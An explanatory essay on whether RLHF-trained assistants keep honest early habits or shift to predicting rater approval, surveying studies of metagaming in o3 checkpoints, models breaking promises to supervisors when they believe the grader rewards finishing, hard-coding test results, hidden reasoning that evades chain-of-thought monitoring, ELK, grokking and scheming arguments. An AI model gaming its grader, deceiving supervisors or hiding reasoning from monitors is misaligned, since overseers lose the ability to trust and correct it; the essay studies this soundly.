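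The post warns against taking the details of its model seriously. The simulations rescale the distances between tasks, so the critical numbers mean little. They also treat every attempt as either entirely reward-seeking or not at all, and assume that ordinary improvement at a task does not help attempts that involve reasoning about reward. This last assumption is especially unrealistic, since a language model that reasons about its grader still needs coding skill. Correcting it would probably make reward-seeking win more easily, according to the post. Nobody had tested the model on real training runs, and the post proposes doing so with small language models whose skill gaps researchers can set.

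The author also doesn't think reward-seeking is inevitable. Even after unlimited training, a model could in principle have memorised a good action for every situation without thinking about reward.

In the comments, one reader objected that the post's model left out how hard each skill is to learn, which could make reward-seeking either more or less likely. Learning to seek reward takes less training if it replaces many local skills, but more if the AI still needs the local skill for every task. Code review seems closer to the second case, since an assistant has to find bugs to win most comparisons, whatever it knows about the raters. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another reader thought the post confused whether an AI plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An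 AI could drift into tampering with its grader through small rewarded steps, without planning to.

### Reasoning about graders in recent models

Reward-seeking has already appeared in practice. *Physics of RL* cites an appendix of the 2025 anti-scheming paper that documents models reasoning about reward, though nobody had tried to teach them to.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced where this reasoning arose in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario the model has been given, such as hidden tests. They examined checkpoints (saved copies) from part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. This part was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety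 training.

Metagaming became more common during this training, on tests of ability as well as tests of alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on anything like these tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also increased in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length. But more reasoning about graders didn't always change the model's behaviour. In a scenario about lying to a safety board, the model considered a growing range of things that might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start.

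A stronger test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by fine-tuning separate copies of the same checkpoint on two sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the program that grades the model rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

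| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This experiment is unusually good at separating learning what a grader wants from learning to act on that information. The documents told the models what the grader wanted but described no AI acting on it, and the fine-tuning didn't reward the models for using it. The late checkpoint used it anyway, so reinforcement learning had apparently already connected beliefs about the grader to behaviour. A model with such a connection can act on each new fact about its graders without further training.

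The researchers found a similar trend with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 kinds of programming task, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some tasks. When the conflict was between authorities other than the grader, the checkpoints' choices changed little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents.

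The experiment was still somewhat unlike RLHF, because the grader in the documents was a program and the checkpoints hadn't had the safety training that might have given them a goodness heuristic. The documents also made honesty more prominent overall, since both versions of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than before the fine-tuning. The difference between the two versions' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

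Anthropic has reported related evidence in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing. Højmark and colleagues describe early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward.

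The drop in reward matters most for the incumbency argument, because it suggests that the model was gaining reward by using what it knew about graders. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the same study, classes the Anthropic findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code, but they don't yet do so very coherently.

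Reasoning about graders seems to be much rarer in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Safety training had mixed effects on it. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers in a scenario about falsifying records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible programming task. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the large fall meant that the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

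Later training may also bring back reasoning about the reward process. A comment under *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes researchers who saw this reasoning increase when they gave safety-trained models further capabilities training. The order matters here because an early goodness heuristic would also be in place before the later training, but the researchers hadn't studied the effect in depth.

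### Why a lack of visible reasoning proves little

The low rates in everyday use are now weaker evidence that assistants rarely predict approval, so they give less support to the incumbency argument. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

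Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that, according to the institute, without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among models the institute had tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

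Guessing that a rater will dislike an unfamiliar warning surely takes less work than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model that can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning could probably make that guess the same way, so its failure to mention raters is only weak evidence that it isn't thinking about them. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the older o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

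### Why an available ability may stay unused

The strongest reason to expect early goodness heuristics to survive is that a model doesn't get reward just for being able to predict approval. Reward strengthens the computations that produced an action, as Turner also argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If an assistant reports a bug only because it noticed the bug, training doesn't strengthen its use of what it knows about its raters. Using that knowledge also wouldn't have gotten it more reward on the 9,900 ratings where approval and goodness agree.

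The research group Geodesic simulates this kind of training in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. In one simulation, two motives succeed equally often, and whichever starts ahead comes to dominate, in line with what Barzdukas and colleagues proved.

In another simulation, the rewards are unequal because honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, while a hack always works. If the AI rarely tries the hack at first, it learns the honest approach and does well for a while, but further training shifts it to the hack. With small batches, a few early hacks that occur by chance can cause this shift even from a starting point that otherwise looked safe. If approval and goodness disagreed on 1% of tasks, predicting approval would have an advantage of one percentage point instead of twenty, so the honest phase would last much longer but would still end.

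One way developers can try to shrink the advantage further is inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that exploiting flaws in the grading is acceptable there. Redwood Research notes that this can let a model with well-intentioned motives earn close to the highest possible reward, because it no longer has to choose between following its instructions and scoring well. According to Højmark and colleagues, the method helps only partly and can still worsen the model's behaviour elsewhere.

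The defence also includes a reply to the argument in *Physics of RL*. In that paper's model, reward-seeking gains from diverse training because it competes with local skills that don't transfer. But a goodness heuristic may transfer as well as reward-seeking does. Habits such as checking a claim before stating it, or admitting that something doesn't work, are as useful in an essay as in a code review. If these habits transfer perfectly, they get about 98,000 attempts' worth of practice across the 99 tasks in the earlier example, while reward-seeking gets 990. Adding tasks increases both in proportion, so the ratio stays at 99 to 1.

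How well this protects the heuristic depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. If they overlook path flaws in code and misread statistics in essays, knowing about one mistake helps little with the other, and a general habit of predicting approval gains little from the variety. If they reward a confident tone everywhere, knowing that helps on every task. Training meant to improve the o3 checkpoints' abilities also made them more likely to follow a grader on questions of honesty that the training hadn't covered. This suggests a harder problem, because an assistant could learn to serve its grader on programming tasks and carry that habit over to human ratings. The habit then wouldn't have to come from the rare disagreements in those ratings.

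That kind of transfer isn't certain. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested, and note that a model might reason about graders on programming tasks but rely on simpler habits of satisfying users in ordinary conversation. A goodness heuristic could then survive in conversation after the model had lost it in programming.

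## Whether simplicity and speed favour approval prediction or goodness

The third reply to the incumbency argument is that training could replace a goodness heuristic with approval prediction even if raters never made a mistake. Many different computations produce the same answers, and training finds some of them more often than others. It may favour those that are short to describe or quick to run, and approval prediction may be shorter or quicker than the heuristic. If training instead favours goodness, that bias would help the heuristic survive some of the raters' mistakes.

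### Short descriptions and little computation

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes simplicity bias from speed bias. Simplicity bias favours a network whose algorithm takes less code to write down, while speed bias favours one whose algorithm needs less computation each time it runs. The two can conflict. A printed table of square roots is long but quick to use, while a rule for calculating them is short but slow. Likewise, an approval predictor can be simpler but slower if it works out what its raters like for each answer instead of storing a list.

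In an idealised version of simplicity bias, each extra bit of description halves a solution's chances, so a solution that takes 10 more bits to describe than another is about 1,000 times less likely. Hubinger thinks developers might overcome a gap of that size between deceptive and honest models with fairly little effort, perhaps by training several models and combining them. A gap of 10,000 bits might force them to redesign training. The gap between approval prediction and goodness could be either size, and it isn't obvious which is simpler.

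Real training has only rough versions of the biases towards simplicity and speed. Weight decay favours computations that need small weights, which is related to, but not the same as, having a short description. A network's size limits how much it can compute per word, but training usually doesn't penalise using more computation within that limit.

Weight decay shows how a training bias could remove an early heuristic that the ratings don't penalise. It shrinks every weight at every step, even when the model's answers are all correct. Smaller weights shrink by less, so training can gradually make the model rely on a different computation that gives the same answers with smaller weights.

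### Which is simpler to aim at

The case for approval prediction starts from how models acquire goals. Hubinger expects a model to pick up rough proxies early in training, as when an agent learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin was always at that end. In a model trained to review code, these might be rules such as "report crashes" and "don't invent sources". The model also keeps learning about the world, including what its training rewards. Eventually this knowledge describes what is rewarded better than the proxies do, and training can improve the model's score by making its decisions depend on that knowledge. Hubinger expects this to happen gradually, with a new circuit first influencing the model's actions alongside the old ones, then replacing them because it does better.

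If human ratings set the target, "what this rater will reward" may be the best description of it. To use that description, the model needs one pointer to something it already represents, while the goodness heuristic may consist of dozens of separate rules. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar case for reward-seeking, which it describes as a simple goal that applies in every context. Unlike a reward-seeker, a schemer also needs extra reasoning along the lines of "score well only while this serves my long-term goal", which may gradually disappear if it never changes what the model does in training.

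But the alternatives to reward-seeking in that argument are scheming and patchworks of motives, and goodness could also be a single goal. Pretraining data includes many discussions of whether answers are correct or helpful, so a pretrained model may have a concept of a good answer that training can target as easily as its concept of an approved one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that schemers and other models alike need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A simpler goal can therefore simplify only how a model points to a concept, since the model needs the concept either way. The same seems true of approval. To predict ratings of code, a model has to know what makes code work, because that explains most of the ratings. It then has to learn where raters go wrong. On this view, approval prediction is goodness plus a correction, which makes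 it slightly more complex unless the model already learned the correction in pretraining.

A model can also point to the wrong target. Hubinger notes that it might aim at what is stored on a certain computer, what a certain person says, or what the head of the company says, and that a wrong choice hurts its performance once training separates them. He compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Approval is similarly ambiguous. It could mean a reviewer's first impression, the reviewer's opinion after testing the code, or the reward model's score. Hubinger doubts that models will care about the reward signal itself, because it is complicated to specify in terms of their environment, and expects simpler targets to involve things like people. This makes the most literal kind of reward-seeking less likely, but it gives little reason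 to expect goodness instead, because "what people like to hear" is about as close to a model's ordinary concepts as "what helps people".

Another of his arguments doesn't carry over to approval prediction. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, so there are a great many possible schemers, and it takes fewer bits to specify one of them. An approval predictor, however, has to aim at approval.

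If a model has both concepts by the time RLHF begins, the difference in length is probably small and could favour either concept. A small difference might still decide the outcome of a very long training run, but in a shorter run the order of learning has more chance to affect the outcome.

### Which is faster to compute

Predicting a rater seems to take an extra step, because the assistant has to find the bug and then work out whether the rater will recognise it. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning schemers do hurts them substantially more than having simpler goals helps them, though he allows that the effect could be too small to matter among other influences on training. But schemers have more to work out than approval predictors, because they have to reason from a long-term goal to the need to score well and keep checking for chances to escape. His estimate therefore supports goodness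 over approval prediction less strongly than it supports honesty over scheming.

On hard questions the comparison can reverse. To judge the "/safedir" check properly, an assistant has to think about neighbouring folder names and about links that lead out of the folder. To predict the rater, it may only need to expect a quick test with one unrelated path. The table gives invented costs for a model that faces 95% easy questions and 5% hard ones:

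| What the model does | Cost of an easy question | Cost of a hard question | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every answer | 2 | 60 | 4.9 | 60 |
| Predicts the rater every time | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Judges easy answers and predicts the rater on hard ones | 2 | 6 | 2.2 | 6 |

A limit on the maximum computation per answer would rule out judging the goodness of every answer. Pressure to reduce average computation would favour judging goodness over predicting approval, but a mixture of the two would do better than either. Hubinger expects something similar for deception. A preference for low average computation would keep a model honest on inputs where there is an easy way to be honest, but perhaps not on inputs that need complex reasoning.

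The mixture is a conditional rule that depends on how hard the question is. It would be an unfortunate rule, because the assistant would be reliable on the questions its users could have answered themselves, and would tell them what they were inclined to believe on the rest. The numbers are based on the assumptions that the model needs little computation to tell which questions are hard, and that raters' beliefs about hard questions are easy to predict, neither of which is always true.

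Carlsmith suggests that developers could put models under time pressure so that scheming hurts their performance more. But time pressure could also favour approval prediction wherever checking the truth takes longer than guessing what the rater thinks.

Developers also have a reason to avoid a strong speed bias. Hubinger cites an experiment on translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text. He infers that simple algorithms do better than fast ones on real-world data, so developers who want capable models will tend to move away from speed bias. Model size is only a rough stand-in for computation, but the result suggests that favouring speed can make models perform worse on new text.

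### The human simulator and the direct translator

The most thorough attempt to use simplicity and speed against approval prediction is the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and its owners pick a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Sometimes the video looks good only because someone has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI has to represent the tampering to predict the video, so the owners add a part called the reporter and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

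They can train the reporter only on cases that people understand. The direct translator, which reads the AI's internal picture of the vault and puts it into human terms, would do well on those cases. So would the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. The direct translator corresponds to goodness, and the human simulator to approval prediction, although translating everything an AI knows is far more ambitious than habitually reporting bugs.

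Both reporters fit flawless training answers equally well, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always favour the translator. They played two roles, a builder who proposes a training method and a breaker who describes a possible AI for which it fails.

Penalising complexity seems to favour the translator over the simulator, but its advantage may shrink as the AI grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the AI's terms. The model of people stays the same size in a larger AI, but the definitions may get longer. For example, an AI that thinks in terms of atoms needs a longer definition of "diamond" than one that thinks in terms of objects.

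They give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Its observers see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of kinds of object with typical behaviour, such as moving diagonally. A simulator needs to store only these behaviours. A translator also has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler.

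**Penalising computation** could favour the translator, because the simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of the scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse work the AI has already done. But if the AI's picture of the world has ten trillion variables, even a brief look at each could take longer than simulating a person. The translator would keep an advantage only if the training questions required hard enough reasoning about what people would infer. The hardest problems, such as decoding an encrypted message, don't help because neither reporter could solve them. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more hopeful than penalising complexity, and couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would make it work.

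They also tried penalising reporters that rely on the later stages of the AI's computation, since the AI should be able to predict whether a thief takes the diamond before it predicts what the camera shows afterwards. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who disables the camera first, and steals the diamond later only if nobody could notice. Once the camera is disabled, the AI can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as the AI has predicted either what is true or what people will believe can therefore answer earlier than an honest reporter, but it will wrongly report that the diamond is safe when the thief goes on to steal it.

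Later proposals met the same kind of difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that a translator reports differences that no human would see. But a simulator can vary its answers just as much by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

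In this exercise, a single counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. The exercise therefore shows that simplicity and speed can favour the simulator, not that they usually do. Several of the counterexamples assume an AI whose concepts are much larger or stranger than ours. A language model trained on people's writing probably represents "this check is insecure" in something close to our terms, so the translation from its concepts to ours would be short. That could change as models become more capable, and Christiano and colleagues think models may become harder to understand.

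They mostly set aside Christiano's earlier worry that a model could reuse an existing ability to predict people. They reasoned that training can favour the simulator even if it has to learn about people from scratch, so preventing reuse wouldn't solve the problem. For an assistant fresh from pretraining, though, reusing that ability avoids most of the intended complexity penalty.

A bias towards honesty would also tolerate only a small number of errors in the training data. Christiano and colleagues call this a margin of error. If a training method favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect, it will still do so when they contain a few mistakes. In their example, an honest reporter that takes 10,000 examples to train could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. A disagreement rate of 1% is more than a hundred times too high.

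They suggest ways of staying within the margin. Developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, or find the few training examples that do most to make the reporter imitate people and label those more carefully. Both would also protect a goodness heuristic, if the developers had judges who could recognise the mistakes.

### How much the order of learning matters

These biases matter most if training reaches much the same solution whatever the model learned first. Hubinger calls this low path dependence, and he found evidence for and against it. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on identical data sometimes handled new tasks very differently, and repeated reinforcement learning runs with the same settings can succeed or fail. But small networks trained on arithmetic for long enough reliably learn the exact algorithm. Other researchers found that gradient descent reaches a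 given solution about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping the sets that perform well does. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

Differences between repeated runs support the incumbency argument only indirectly. They show that chance events in training can affect the result, but not that a model keeps the tendency it learns first.

Even with high path dependence, Hubinger doubts that a model would keep good early proxies. He agrees they would be stable if they became perfect before the model understood its training, because no change could then improve the score. But he thinks the proxies are unlikely to become perfect first if the goal is complex. Improving a proxy that is already good brings little reward, while learning more about the world keeps improving performance, and developers use far more computation for pretraining than for fine-tuning. He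 also assumes training so varied that every flaw in a proxy eventually lowers the model's score.

In RLHF, a perfect proxy would have to match the ratings, not just be good. A goodness heuristic that loses 1% of comparisons isn't perfect, so it lacks the stability Hubinger describes. His argument shows that a better-scoring alternative exists and that training creates some pressure towards it. It gives little indication of how fast training would move, and the more cautious versions of the incumbency argument depend on that speed. If the raters made no predictable mistakes, the heuristic would be stable by his own reasoning.

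Carlsmith is more hopeful about the early period. Until a model understands its situation, training penalises schemer-like goals whenever they lower the model's reward, and developers could deliberately strengthen that pressure. This works less well against approval prediction, because simple flattery can earn reward from the start.

### When training replaces a solution that already works

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, answering all of them correctly but failing on new ones. Much later, it switches to a general method that works on both. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, using one-layer transformers, which are small versions of the networks behind language models. The networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113.

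Varma and colleagues propose that networks switch from memorising to a general method because weight decay favours efficient circuits, meaning those that produce confident answers from small weights. The switch requires that both methods fit the training data, that the general method is more efficient, and that it is slower to learn, since otherwise it would lead from the start. In a simulation that met all three conditions, the general method took over, but it never grew when they made it less efficient than memorising.

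So a method that fits the data perfectly can still be replaced by a more efficient one, but not by a less efficient one. Being learned first didn't protect a method much either. Memorising needs more weight with every added example, while the general method needs the same weight for any number of examples, so memorising is more efficient below a certain dataset size. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the general method and trained them further on small subsets of the data. Below a sharp threshold in subset size, accuracy on the remaining examples fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the strength of the weight decay didn't affect the final accuracy.

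The two methods could coexist close to the threshold. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended with a mixture of the two that got only some new examples right. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before improving.

Unlike memorisation, a goodness heuristic works on new ratings as well as old ones, so more data doesn't make it less efficient. Only the exceptions to it need more storage as ratings accumulate. If raters made no predictable mistakes, approval prediction would have to be more efficient in some other way, such as by using a single pointer instead of many rules.

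The formula in the simulation also shows how an incumbent could block a more efficient rival. A circuit that supplies a share w of the output has a weight-decay cost of

P² · w^(2/κ)

where P is the size of the weights it would need to supply all of the output, and κ is the number of layers that have to grow together. Take a rival whose P² is half the incumbent's. If κ is 1, training settles on a mixture in which the rival supplies two thirds of the output. If κ is 3, weight decay shrinks the rival while it supplies less than a ninth of the output, and lets it take over once it supplies more.

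The strongest version of the incumbency argument depends on a barrier of this kind. The evidence is only suggestive, because in the formula the circuits already exist and only their strength changes. A model that learned to predict people in pretraining might also start above the threshold.

### An early strategy that fades

Language models can learn a task from examples in their prompt, which is called in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear early in training and later disappear, even though it solves the task. They showed small transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. The ninth character always appeared among the first eight, so a transformer could copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout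 training, so a transformer could instead store the labels in its weights.

The networks learned to copy first. Over as many as 50 million training steps, copying then faded and the networks slowly came to use stored labels instead, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier research with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, so it did not show the decline.

Copying faded in networks of every depth tested, and when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word representations from a language model. It faded more slowly with 12,800 kinds of character than with 1,600. It also lasted longer when some characters were moderately more common than others, but the networks never learned to copy when a few were extremely common. The researchers ran each experiment only twice, though the two runs looked similar.

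This counts against assuming that a heuristic will last if it fits perfectly early in training. Copying gave the right answer on every training example, and the data contained nothing equivalent to a case where approval and goodness disagree.

Two further results show when the early strategy can last. A penalty on large weights, up to a certain strength, seemed to stop the fading. Varma and colleagues suspect that copying is the more efficient circuit. If so, the same pressure that removes the early strategy in grokking preserves it here. A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), changed the data instead. When the image to be labelled exactly matched one of the examples, the rival strategy lost its long-run advantage, and copying, which the networks learn faster, persisted.

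That is close to what the incumbency argument predicts for a goodness heuristic when raters make no systematic errors against it. If nothing favours approval prediction in the long run, the tendency that forms faster can persist. If something does favour it, a good early fit would only delay the shift to approval prediction, perhaps by a very long time.

### From small networks to post-training

Post-training gives weight decay much less time to act. In the version of Adam that Varma and colleagues used, a weight that nothing sustains shrinks at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. At illustrative settings of 0.001 and 1, it halves in about 700 steps. At 0.000001 and 0.1, which are closer to fine-tuning settings, halving takes about 7 million steps. Grokking also happens without weight decay, but it is slower and often much harder to produce. Varma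 and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why it happens in that case.

The small networks also started from random weights, and weight decay pulled them towards zero. An assistant in RLHF starts from a pretrained model, and the usual drift penalty pulls it towards the behaviour of an earlier version, whether or not that behaviour was simple. Pretraining is more likely to have a strong simplicity bias, since it lasts far longer, and it may influence which concepts an assistant can easily use later.

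A sudden and complete switch is also less likely in a language model. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation of grokking assumes two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas a realistic model combines many circuits that differ in efficiency and how fast they form. If approval prediction did begin to replace the goodness heuristic because of its simplicity or speed, a code reviewer would more plausibly lose the heuristic for one kind of flaw at a time.
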